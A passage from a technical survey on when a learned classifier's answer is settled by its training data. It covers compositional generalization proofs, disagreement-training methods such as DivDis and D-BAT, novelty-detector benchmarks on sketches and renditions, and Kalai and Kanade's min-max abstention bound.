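GeoQuery, a standard dataset of 880 questions about US geography, was a harder test because the modelling assumptions are false there. A word's meaning can depend on its neighbours. For example, "largest" means "longest" in "largest river" but not in "largest city". So Khani and colleagues used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. They also marked each predicate with its position in the query, so that the system could assemble the predicates into a full query, or logical form. Even with these changes, no mapping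 fitted all the training questions, so they dropped the ones that the best mapping didn't match exactly.

With 600 training questions and 280 test questions, the system recovered the predicates for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of these, only one way of assembling the predicates matched a pattern from training, so the system produced the full logical form for 59% of the test questions, with 100% precision. This precision is an experimental result, because the proof guarantees it only if the class contains a true mapping. The system produced logical forms for about 165 questions, so seeing no errors is still compatible with an underlying error rate of almost 2%.

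The version that allows negative numbers worked better on GeoQuery than the version that forbids them. One predicate occurs in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. A mapping can represent this by adding the predicate for every question and subtracting it for each proper noun. Allowing negative numbers brought the hypothesis class closer to the truth here, although it had seemed to be only a computational shortcut that made the settled set smaller.

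The best parser at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, but no guarantee about which answers were correct. Khani and colleagues suggest using unanimity to certify some of such a parser's answers, or using unanimity as a first filter and passing the remaining questions to people.

### Which labels to ask for

A label for "area of Ohio" wouldn't help the learner choose among the four mappings, because they all predict the same one. In the linear version, it would add an equation that the learner could already derive from the other three. A label for "area in Ohio" would leave only one mapping, because each predicts a different meaning. If a person's label for "area of Ohio" contradicted the agreed answer, it would show that a training label was wrong or that the true mapping was not in the class.

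This makes it easy to apply the active learning rule from the previous section, which requests labels only for disputed inputs. The learner goes through the unlabelled sentences one at a time and requests a label only if the sentence is outside the row space of those already labelled. It needs as many labels as the rank of S, which is the size of the largest set of sentences in which none is a combination of the others. The rank can't exceed the number of different words, so the artificial data needs at most 50 labels for 120 sentences. In Khani and colleagues' experiment, choosing sentences this way gave the same recall as random choice with half as many labels.

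### Guarantees for neural networks

A neural network can do much more than add up word meanings, which makes guarantees harder to get. If a class of networks can memorize every combination separately, networks in that class can fit the same training data and still label new combinations differently. Recent proofs therefore add assumptions about how the parts combine.

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition for guaranteed success on new combinations and verifies the proof with the proof checker Lean. In Li's small example, a network reads three bits and should output 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Training covers every input except 100 and 110. The network first computes a middle value from the first two bits, then combines it with the third bit. Suppose the middle value can take only two values:

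1. In training, 001 gives 1, while 011 and 101 both give 0. The third bit is the same in all three, so the middle value for 00 must differ from those for 01 and 10.
2. With only two values available, 01 and 10 must share one.
3. The input 100 must therefore get the same output as the training input 010, which is 1.

By the same reasoning, 110 must have the same output as 000, which is 0. If a third intermediate value were possible, the network could use it only for 10 and output anything for 100. In general, Li's condition requires the network's structure to match the task's, and each intermediate value to preserve only the distinctions the task needs. Every input to each component must also have occurred in training. The proof that the condition is necessary assumes this last requirement.

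Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove a result for classifiers that is closer to the Ohio example. They use photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. If training includes no waterbirds on land, that group can still be written as landbird on land, minus landbird on water, plus waterbird on water. They assume that the log-probability of an image is a sum of separate terms for the bird and the background, apart from a normalizing constant. Any model of this form that matches the three training groups exactly also matches the fourth. They also prove that the guarantee doesn't extend to combinations that this arithmetic can't produce. With m attributes that each take d values, there are dᵐ combinations, but a random sample of about 2c(md + d log d) is enough to determine all of them with probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large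 enough.

Real photographs don't satisfy these assumptions exactly. In tests that left out each of the four groups in turn, their method averaged 79% accuracy on its worst group. Ordinary training averaged 43%, and two existing methods that correct for unequal group sizes averaged about 75%.

The training combinations also have to link the parts together. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, study tasks built from several modules and show that if the modules fall into two groups that never occur together in training, different rules can produce identical training data, so no learner can be sure of the combinations that mix the groups. When training covered the modules well, standard networks generalized to new combinations as the dataset and the network grew. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a fairly small network can represent the right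 solution, but it is an open question whether training is guaranteed to find it.

A trained network can get a new input wrong even when every rule of the right kind that fits the training data gives the same answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, trained models to add two numbers from −4 to 4, using only pairs that included a zero. If the rule is additive, these examples determine the answer for every other pair. The answer to 3 + 4, for instance, is the answer to 3 + 0 plus the answer to 0 + 4 minus the answer to 0 + 0. One of their models, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, learned every training pair perfectly but gave only two-thirds of the correct sum on new pairs, or about 4.7 for 3 + 4. It had memorized part of each training answer separately for each pair, and that part was missing for new pairs. Image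 networks trained on a similar task also gave sums that were too small.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also seem better at new combinations than they are. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the result of applying a sequence of operations to a string, such as sorting its letters and keeping only the vowels. The models did well on many new sequences, but mainly on those with the same overall effect as a training sequence. When the test included only sequences with new effects, accuracy fell to almost zero. Models that also learned to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, but did worse when operations appeared in positions that were rare in training.

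## Checking agreement when the hypotheses cannot be listed

In the weather example, the learner could check all six remaining rules. In the language example, it could compare two suitably random mappings. Neither method works for most neural networks, because there are far too many networks to list and ordinary training doesn't pick among them at random. A learner can instead search for a hypothesis that fits the data but gives the input a different label, or try to prove that there isn't one.

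### The opposite-label test

The most direct check needs only a way to fit hypotheses to data. The learner adds the new input to the training data with one of the possible labels, tries to find a hypothesis that fits all of it, and repeats this for every other label. If only one label allows a fit, the input is settled and that label is the answer. If two or more do, the input is disputed.

In the threshold example, 10 is labelled no and 20 is labelled yes. A threshold that labels 1,000 as no would have to be above 1,000, so it would also label 20 as no, which contradicts the training data. The learner can therefore fit the training data with 1,000 labelled yes, but not with 1,000 labelled no. It can fit the data with either label for 15.

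The test also works for the lines through the origin, where the training points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are positive. Labelling (100, 100) negative adds the condition 100w₁ + 100w₂ ≤ 0, which no weights can satisfy along with the two conditions from the training data. Standard linear programming software detects such contradictions quickly, without listing any separators.

A learner that already has a fitted model can skip refitting for the label that model predicts. With ten possible labels, each new input then needs nine refits, which take little compute for a linear separator but a great deal for a large network.

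If some training labels may be wrong, the learner can accept any hypothesis that disagrees with at most a set number of them, as in the language example.

### Distance to the nearest disputed input

Balcan and colleagues turn the search for a disagreeing pair into an optimization problem. They want answers that stay correct even if an adversary has slightly altered the input, so they look for the disputed input z′ that is closest to the new input z. For linear separators, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the problem is to choose w, w′ and z′ so as to

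minimize ‖z − z′‖²

subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 0 and yᵢ(w′ · xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every training example,

(w · z′)(w′ · z′) ≤ 0, and ‖w‖ = ‖w′‖ = 1.

The first line of conditions requires both separators to fit the training data, and the product condition requires that they disagree about z′ or that z′ lie on the boundary of one of them. The square root of the minimum is how far an adversary would have to move z to put its label in doubt. If z is already disputed, this distance is zero.

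For (100, 100), the nearest disputed points lie just beyond (60, 120), which is on the edge of the settled wedge, so the distance is about 45. The training point (1, 2) is also on that edge, so its distance is zero. The input far from the data can therefore be changed much more than the training example before the hypotheses disagree on its label.

For other hypothesis classes, Balcan and colleagues suggest a version that replaces the strict conditions with penalties:

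minimize ‖z − z′‖² + λ[R(h, S ∪ {(z′, 0)}) + R(h′, S ∪ {(z′, 1)})]

Here R is a hypothesis's error rate on the examples listed, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the opposite-label test with a movable input. The solver looks for a z′ as close to z as possible, along with an h that fits the training data with z′ labelled 0 and an h′ that fits it with z′ labelled 1. The nearest input on which two hypotheses that fit the training data disagree incurs no penalty, so the minimum can't exceed that input's squared distance from z. If the solver finds the true minimum, the resulting distance is never larger than the true distance to that input.

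However, the distance can be far too small. Both hypotheses could be the learner's existing model, with z′ placed exactly at z. One of them then gets one example wrong, which adds a penalty of only λ/(n + 1), where n is the number of training examples. With 999 examples and λ = 1, the method can't report a distance above about 0.03 for any input, no matter how strongly the data determines its label. The penalty has to grow with the training set to prevent this.

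Balcan and colleagues also describe a shortcut for linear separators when the data has a suitable bell-like distribution. The learner trains one separator and answers if the input is far enough from its boundary and not too far from the centre of the data. The limit on distance is needed because a slight tilt of the boundary changes the labels of points far out. But this limit makes the shortcut partly a novelty detector, so it could reject an input like (100, 100).

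### Why flexible networks can fit either label

A large neural network can often memorize its training examples, including wrongly labelled ones, so adding one more example with an arbitrary label rarely makes the data impossible to fit. Suppose an engineer adds the photo of the white Soviet tank to the training set with the label "US". The network can keep its old answers for green tanks and make an exception for white paint. The photo then counts as disputed under the test, and so would almost any other new photo.

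The opposite error occurs if training stops before it finds a network that fits the added label, although one exists. A failed training run therefore doesn't prove that no such network exists, whereas software can prove this for linear separators. The result for a network can depend on how long the engineer trains it. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to run their method efficiently for neural networks.

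An engineer can narrow the class to exclude arbitrary exceptions, for example by requiring the network's output to change gradually. Such a limit can also let the engineer prove agreement without retraining.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

In *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, Khosravani (2026) splits an image classifier into an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a classification head, which turns the embedding into a score for each class. The encoder stays fixed, so the hypotheses are the possible heads. The method takes the embeddings, some labelled images and a limit on how fast a head's scores can change as the embedding changes. It returns the labels that remain possible for each unlabelled image.

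The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the head predicts that class. Khosravani assumes that the margin of class c changes by at most L_c per unit of distance between embeddings (a Lipschitz condition). Each labelled image i also has a known minimum margin mᵢ for its correct class.

If the correct class leads by at least mᵢ, every other class trails by at least mᵢ, so its margin is at most −mᵢ. Moving away from the labelled image can raise that margin only at the permitted rate. For an unlabelled image u, the margin of class c is therefore at most

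UB_c(u) = the smallest value of −mᵢ + L_c · ‖z_u − zᵢ‖, over all labelled images i whose class is not c,

where z_u and zᵢ are the embeddings. If this upper bound is negative, no head in the class can predict c for that image. If only one class is left after these eliminations, its label is forced.

Suppose the embeddings are points on a line and the rate limit is 1. One labelled example of class A is at 0 and one of class B is at 10, each with a margin of 3.

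| Point | Upper bound for A | Upper bound for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 + 8 = 5 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Forced to A |
| 5 | −3 + 5 = 2 | −3 + 5 = 2 | Left open |
| −50 | −3 + 60 = 57 | −3 + 50 = 47 | Left open |

If the class contained only thresholds with A on the low side, every hypothesis that fits the training data would label −50 as A, because the change to B would have to come somewhere between 0 and 10. The rate limit, however, allows a second change below 0. A head's margin for A can fall from 3 at 0 to zero at −3, and the head can predict B below that point.

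In this case, each label is forced only within 3 units of its labelled example, which is the margin divided by the rate. If all classes have the same rate limit L, the forced region always consists of balls of radius mᵢ/L around the labelled examples. The test then works like a novelty detector that measures distance in the embedding, with a separate cut-off for each labelled example.

Adding forced labels to the training data can't extend this reach because, as Khosravani proves, it leaves the version space unchanged. In the example, the point 2 is certain to have a margin of at least 1 for A, so its label extends one more unit, to 3, which is also where the original example's reach ends.

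An image that looks strange to a person may still have a familiar embedding. If the encoder ignores paint, the white Soviet tank's embedding is close to those of the green ones, and the tank can get a forced label. But if the encoder also ignores the difference between two kinds of tank, the head can't tell them apart.

### Coverage on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Khosravani tested the method on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The encoder was a standard network trained on each dataset's training images. The system then received labels for a small share of the test images and tried to determine the labels of the rest. The table gives the highest coverage it reached.

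| Dataset | How the labelled images were chosen | 0.5% labelled | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Most new neighbours | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | At random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Farthest from those already chosen | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | Most new neighbours | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN | At random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
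| SVHN | Farthest from those already chosen | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

On CIFAR-10, 50 well-chosen labels covered about 8,000 of the 10,000 images. Such high coverage is possible if the encoder has already placed most images of a class close together. The test images were ordinary images from the same datasets, so the figures don't show how many unfamiliar images the method could cover.

On SVHN, coverage fell from 78% to 61% as the number of labels chosen for their neighbours increased tenfold. With a fixed hypothesis class, extra labels can never make hypotheses disagree on an input where they previously agreed. Here the class changed, because Khosravani retrained the head each time and used it to set the margins and rate limits. Because of the margins, a head also counts only if it is about as confident on the labelled images as the trained one. Agreement among these heads implies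 a correct answer only under further assumptions, such as the classes being well separated in the embedding.

Khosravani reports that the method often makes few errors on the images it labels, but that ordinary confidence thresholds can reach higher coverage.

### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to look for disagreement by training several models to fit the same labelled data but differ on other inputs. Two such methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, take a labelled training set and a set of unlabelled inputs, and return a few models whose predictions an engineer can compare.

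Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis. It is a single network with several heads, each of which learns to label the training data correctly. On the unlabelled inputs, the training reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. The full objective is

the sum of the heads' training losses + λ₁ · (mutual information between pairs) + λ₂ · (a penalty for unrealistic label frequencies),

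where the last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label.

Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two heads can disagree on everything and still use the same feature. In the tank example, one head could label bright photos Soviet while the other labelled them US. Knowing one head's answer would reveal the other's, so their mutual information would be high. If the unlabelled photos contain equal numbers of Soviet and US tanks in both bright and dim light, a head that uses brightness and one that uses tank type have no mutual information, although they agree on half of the photos. DivDis can therefore leave some agreement, including on the white Soviet tank in bright snow.

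Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on points in the plane. The training examples came from two opposite quadrants, so many straight lines could separate the two groups, and the heads' boundaries together covered the range of lines that fit the data. Such coverage is much harder to confirm for large networks, because nobody can draw their whole version space.

The DivDis experiments also included a version of the waterbird task in which every training picture showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so both the bird and the background predicted the label perfectly. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached only 35% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Using some extra labels to pick the better of the two networks raised this to 36%, which suggests that neither relied much on the bird. Choosing between two DivDis heads in the same way gave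 82%.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the training data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. For two classes, its penalty for agreement on an input is

−log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give each label. If both give class 1 a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 1.7. If the second model gives it only 10%, the penalty falls to about 0.2. With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues group all labels except one model's prediction into a single "other" class.

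D-BAT trains a second model to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first model on unlabelled inputs. "Agree to Disagree" proves that this works in a simple case where two features, such as colour and shape, both predict the training labels perfectly. If the first model uses only colour and the unlabelled inputs contain colours and shapes in new combinations, the second model will use only shape. The paper also tests D-BAT on coloured handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in training but a random colour in the test. Ordinary training gave 12% accuracy, close to chance for ten digits, while the better of the two D-BAT models reached 90%.

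The choice of unlabelled data can matter a great deal. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and only the photograph determined the test label. Chance accuracy was 50%. The better D-BAT model reached 73% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only 58% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

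Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails when it is easier to tell the training inputs from the unlabelled ones than to learn a new feature. The second model can then copy the first on anything that looks like training data and reverse its answer on everything else. In the tank example, it might learn to reverse the first model's label for any photograph containing snow. The white Soviet tank would then appear disputed, for the same reason that a flexible network can pass the opposite-label test with either label.

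DivDis can have this problem too. If the unlabelled inputs were all settled and had a mixture of labels, two correct heads would always agree, so their mutual information would be high. Training would then push their predictions apart, and if the network were flexible enough, the heads might end up disagreeing on settled inputs.

### Flaws in the disagreement objectives

Gradient-based training can't directly maximize the number of disagreements, because a small change to a model usually leaves that number the same. Methods of this kind therefore use a smooth loss function instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that two common loss functions used for this purpose can favour the wrong model.

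They consider a "critic", a model that should agree with a reference model on training inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The quantity to maximize is

α · (share of new inputs on which they disagree) − (share of training inputs on which they disagree),

where α sets the relative weight of the two goals. A substitute loss is consistent if coming ever closer to its best value also brings the critic ever closer to the best value of this quantity. The definition allows unlimited data and any function as the critic. Marchant and colleagues prove that the losses proposed in 2023 by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. With two classes, both are consistent. They don't prove that D-BAT's loss is inconsistent, only noting that it has no formal guarantee.

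The loss from Ginsberg and colleagues rewards the critic for spreading probability across all the other labels, although one other label is enough for a disagreement. Suppose there are ten classes and disagreeing on a certain input is worth twice as much as agreeing, so the critic should disagree. This loss is lowest when the critic gives the reference model's label a probability of one third and each of the other nine about 7%. The reference model's label is then still the most likely one, so the critic agrees.

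Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability that the critic gives the reference model's label. They give a proof that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the same example casts doubt on that. The total loss is again lowest when p is one third, however the critic divides the other two thirds. If the critic divides them evenly among the nine other labels, its most probable label is still the reference model's. Consistency seems to need a further condition, such as most of the remaining probability going to a single label.

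In practice, the new loss found more disagreement than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of models and changes in the data that Marchant and colleagues tested. A weaker search is dangerous for a system that defers on disagreement, because it can miss the hypotheses that disagree and make disputed inputs look settled.

The inconsistency arises only where training and new inputs overlap, because elsewhere the critic can disagree without fitting the training data any worse. If the critic could be any function, a perfect search would bring back the opposite problem, since the critic would disagree on every input outside the training distribution and none of those inputs would count as settled. A better loss finds more of the disagreement that the class allows, but the engineer still has to choose a class in which that disagreement is informative.

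### Disagreement on blurred images

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for disagreement training. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) use satellite images and spiking neural networks, which pass signals as brief pulses and can save energy on suitable hardware. They freeze a trained network and attach five small classification heads. Heads trained in the ordinary way on the same features and labels can end up making nearly the same predictions, which Anumasa and colleagues call diversity collapse.

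To prevent it, Anumasa and colleagues blur about 30% of the images during training. The heads learn to label the clear images correctly, while a second term in the objective rewards them for predicting differently on the blurred ones. The method needs no separate set of unlabelled inputs. They chose blur because it made five independently trained networks disagree strongly while preserving the broad layout of each scene. Rotating the images by 90 degrees had little effect.

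The heads were judged by how well their uncertainty separated familiar images from images in other datasets. On one of these datasets, where chance is 50%, three frozen networks with five heads apiece together scored 97.1%, compared with 94.8% for an ensemble of five complete networks, and used 38% fewer parameters. With a different type of network, the score improved by only 0.3 percentage points.

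This tests novelty detection, though, and a method can do well on it by disagreeing on settled inputs. One of the other datasets contained classes that overlapped in meaning with the training classes. If the heads agreed on the correct label for such an image, this could count as a failure to detect an unfamiliar input. The heads also share frozen features, so they can't disagree about a distinction that those features don't preserve.

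### Enlarging the set of hypotheses or sampling from it

When a learner can't check the version space exactly, it can check a larger set that contains it or a smaller set drawn from it. With the larger set, the learner can miss agreement that exists, and with the smaller set it can find agreement that the full version space doesn't have.

Enlarging the set can cause needless deferral, but it can't create false agreement, as with the relaxed constraints in the language example. Khosravani's rate limit can also cause needless deferral if the true head is linear, because the limit admits many nonlinear heads too.

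If two hypotheses in a sample fit the data but label an input differently, the input is certainly disputed, but agreement across the sample is much weaker evidence that all the hypotheses agree. For example, 90% of the thresholds between 10 and 20 label 19 yes and the rest label it no, so five drawn at random would all agree on it about 59% of the time, and 30 would all agree about 4% of the time. Separately trained networks can be worse than a random sample, since they may all learn the same easy feature, as the two waterbird networks apparently did.

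A well-chosen sample of hypotheses can be more useful than a large one. A threshold just above 10 and one at exactly 20 disagree on almost every disputed number, so these two are more useful than 30 random thresholds. Disagreement training tries to find such extreme hypotheses in classes where nobody knows what they look like. It can also overestimate disagreement if its models disagree only by making arbitrary exceptions that the engineer never meant to allow.

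A system could use both approximations. It would answer when the larger set agreed, and defer when a sample of models that fit the data disagreed. If the larger set disagreed but the sample agreed, the input's status would remain unknown, and a cautious system would defer. Exact checks leave few such cases for thresholds or linear separators, but most unfamiliar inputs could remain unknown for neural networks, because bounds like Khosravani's cover only inputs close to the labelled examples.

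## What novelty detectors do with these inputs, and what each rule costs

A novelty detector gives each input a score without having to search through hypotheses, and the system defers if the score is past a cut-off. Many detectors for images attach to an already trained classifier, so they add little computation.

### How a detector scores an input

Guglielmo and Masana (2026) list the formulas of eleven detectors in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Each detector starts from the image's embedding, the classifier's scores for each class, or both.

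The simplest detectors use confidence. One flags an image if the probability of its most likely class is low. Another uses the energy score, the logarithm of Σ exp(score of class c) over all classes, and flags the image if the result is low, which means no class has a high score.

Other detectors use distance. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest value, over all classes c, of

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

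where z is the image's embedding, μ_c is the average embedding of the training images in class c, and Σ here is a matrix that describes how embeddings spread around their class averages. This also works as an estimate of density. If the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, a larger distance from the centre means that training images are rarer there. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest training embeddings instead, and a detector called ViM combines distance with energy.

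None of these scores compares the hypotheses that fit the training data. In the tank example, adding the rule "Soviet if the tank is green and the light is bright" put the white Soviet tank's label in doubt. A detector attached to a trained network would give that photograph the same score with or without that rule, because the score depends on one network and not on which other rules fit.

A score can also be high on a disputed input. In the example of lines through the origin, suppose the learner chooses the weights (1, 1) and converts the weighted sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The disputed point (3, −1) has a sum of 2 and gets a probability of 88%, so a confidence detector with a cut-off of 85% accepts it.

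The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher familiarity score to a random image it should accept than to a random image it should reject. Guessing gives 50%. A detector's AUROC can depend heavily on the network. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on ImageNet, ASH-S, which prunes and rescales the embedding, had an AUROC of 90% with one network and 27% with another.

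Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image is more familiar than any other, but the detectors still tended to rate blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

### Cartoons and sketches of known classes

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize dogs from photographs, and someone gives it a cartoon or pencil sketch of one. The picture is unlike the training images, but "dog" is still the right label. Researchers who study detectors generally want them to accept such pictures. *COOkeD* (2025) counts known classes in a new style as familiar, because the classifier should be able to label them.

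Two image collections test this for ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains renditions in various styles. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives examples from ImageNet-R, a cartoon king penguin and a toy cheeseburger.

Older benchmarks did not require detectors to accept known classes in new styles, and the images to reject often differed in style as well as class, so a detector could do well by recognizing style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a score designed to detect style, using only low-level image statistics, was almost perfect on a classic benchmark of handwritten digits. Earlier detectors were also nearly perfect on the classic tests, but their performance fell sharply on full-spectrum benchmarks, which require them to accept known classes in new styles.

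*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ran a full-spectrum test on ImageNet, in which detectors had to reject new classes but accept corrupted images, new styles and a fresh set of photographs along with the ordinary test images. Adding these extra images lowered the AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 percentage points on the new classes that are hardest to detect. The simple confidence score fell from 76% to 61%. The smallest drop, from 73% to 66%, came from a method that sorts classes into broader groups. The best combination in the full-spectrum test used training images mixed with altered copies of themselves and reached 70%.

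These averages include many ordinary photographs, which hide part of the problem. Yang and colleagues tested each kind of image separately against photographs of new classes that they chose to resemble ImageNet in style. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 networks for five of their nine detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs of known classes | ImageNet-R renditions of known classes | Sketches of known classes |
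|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

All nine detectors scored below 50% on renditions and sketches, so they usually rated a rendition or sketch of a known class as stranger than a photograph of an unknown class. These figures imply that if an engineer set the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen photograph of an unknown class, the nearest-neighbour detector would reject about 74% of the sketches on average, and the confidence detector about 54%.

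A much smaller change can also affect the detectors' ratings. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that three detectors had rated more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs. The classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but the energy score now rated it more familiar than only 84% of the new-class photographs, and the other two detectors rated it more familiar than only about 61%.

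Newer detectors have the same weakness, at least to some degree. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. They split the ImageNet classes into closely related known and unknown halves, with Dalmatians in one half and Great Pyrenees dogs in the other. Adding new styles and corruptions lowered every method's AUROC by 4 to 7 percentage points. The best method fell from 81% to 75%. Here the unknown classes also appeared in new styles, so a strange style was no longer a sign of an unknown class. This may be why the drops were smaller than in OpenOOD.

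None of these benchmarks measures how many settled inputs a detector blocks. A sketch of a dog has a correct label, but nobody has checked whether every network that fits ImageNet would give it that label. Some rejections are useful, because classifiers make more mistakes on new styles. In the OpenOOD tests, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary test images to 54% once the altered images were included. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a detector had to accept only the images that the classifier labelled correctly. The confidence score's AUROC on sketches rose from 46% to 77%, but the nearest-neighbour score was still slightly worse than guessing. Low confidence was therefore a reasonable sign that the classifier would mislabel a sketch, but distance from the training images was not.

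### Choosing deferrals by their worst-case cost

Whether a needless deferral matters depends on how bad it is compared with a mistake. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a penalty of 1 to each mistake and a smaller penalty α to each deferral. The loss is the average penalty per test input.

Their learner first fits a hypothesis h to the labelled training data. It then receives a batch of n test inputs without labels and chooses a set A of inputs to defer on. If the true rule were g, its loss would be

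loss(g, A) = (1/n) · [α · |A| + number of inputs outside A on which g and h disagree].

The true rule is unknown, but under realizability it is in the version space V. Min-max abstention chooses the A that minimizes the largest loss over all g in V. The learner has all the information this calculation requires, and its actual loss can't exceed the resulting value.

Min-max abstention never defers on a settled input. Every g in V agrees with h there, so deferring would add α/n to the loss without preventing any possible mistake. It defers on disputed inputs only if this lowers the worst-case loss.

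Kalai and Kanade illustrate the difference with a figure in which the training inputs come from only part of the region that the test inputs come from. Suppose 90% of test inputs fall inside this training region and 10% fall outside. A learner that knew the region's boundary could answer inside it and defer outside, for a loss of 0.1α plus a small amount for mistakes. Min-max abstention isn't given the boundary, but deferring on exactly the outside inputs is one of the choices it compares, so its worst-case loss can't be higher. In the figure it is lower, because min-max abstention can answer outside inputs on which the remaining hypotheses agree and defer on inside inputs where their disagreement could add a lot of loss.

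### The bound and how it works

With P and Q again standing for the distributions of training and test inputs, the total variation distance |P − Q| is half the sum, over all inputs, of the difference between their probabilities under P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. For n training examples, n test inputs and a class with VC dimension d, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

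α · |P − Q| + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

The proof compares min-max abstention with a learner that knows which inputs have shifted:

1. Replacing a share |P − Q| of the test inputs, on average, would turn the test set into a sample from P. Call the inputs that need replacing M.
2. Deferring on exactly M would cost α · |P − Q| on average. Min-max abstention has a worst-case loss at least as low as this choice would give.
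3. The inputs outside M belong to a sample from P. Any hypothesis that agrees with h on all the training data is unlikely to disagree with it on many of these inputs, and the last term of the bound covers these disagreements.

Step 3 depends on a shuffling argument. Suppose two hypotheses disagree on k of 2n inputs from the same distribution. A random split of these inputs into n for training and n for testing puts all k disagreements in the test half with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The hypotheses can label the 2n inputs in at most (2n)ᵈ ways, so there are few enough pairs for this bound to limit the disagreement of every pair at once.

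With α = 0.1, |P − Q| = 0.1, d = 5 and n = 10,000, the bound is

0.1 · 0.1 + 10 · log₂(30,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025.

Deferring on every input would cost 0.1. Answering every input could cost about 0.115 if the learner got all the shifted inputs wrong.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the test inputs between 0 and ½. Then |P − Q| is ½ and the bound is about 0.065 for the same α, d and n, even though the training data covers the whole range of test inputs. Kalai and Kanade also prove a version that counts deferral only where test inputs are more than k times as common as training inputs, and multiplies the other term by k. With k = 2, this version gives about 0.030.

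Neither version takes into account whether the hypotheses agree on inputs far from the training data. If P and Q don't overlap, the first bound is 0.115, which is worse than deferring on everything. But if the hypotheses are thresholds and the test numbers are all far above the training numbers, min-max abstention answers all of them correctly.

The method requires finding the g in V that disagrees most with h on the inputs the learner plans to answer. Kalai and Kanade do this by adding those inputs to the training data with the opposite of h's labels, giving the original examples far more weight, and training again. This is the opposite-label test applied to a whole batch. The learner repeats it while adjusting which inputs it defers on. The method works if training always finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error, but finding it can be infeasible even for simple classes.

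### A class in which every new input is disputed

Kalai and Kanade object to deferring on every disputed input because a learner that does this can defer on the whole test set, even when P and Q are the same. This can happen even with a very simple class that has one hypothesis for each possible input, where each hypothesis labels its own input positive and all others negative.

Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and all 10,000 training examples are labeled no. The data rules out only the hypotheses whose single yes is one of the training numbers. For any new number x, the hypothesis that labels only x yes still fits, and so do hypotheses that label x no. The hypotheses that fit therefore disagree about every new number, and more training data doesn't change this.

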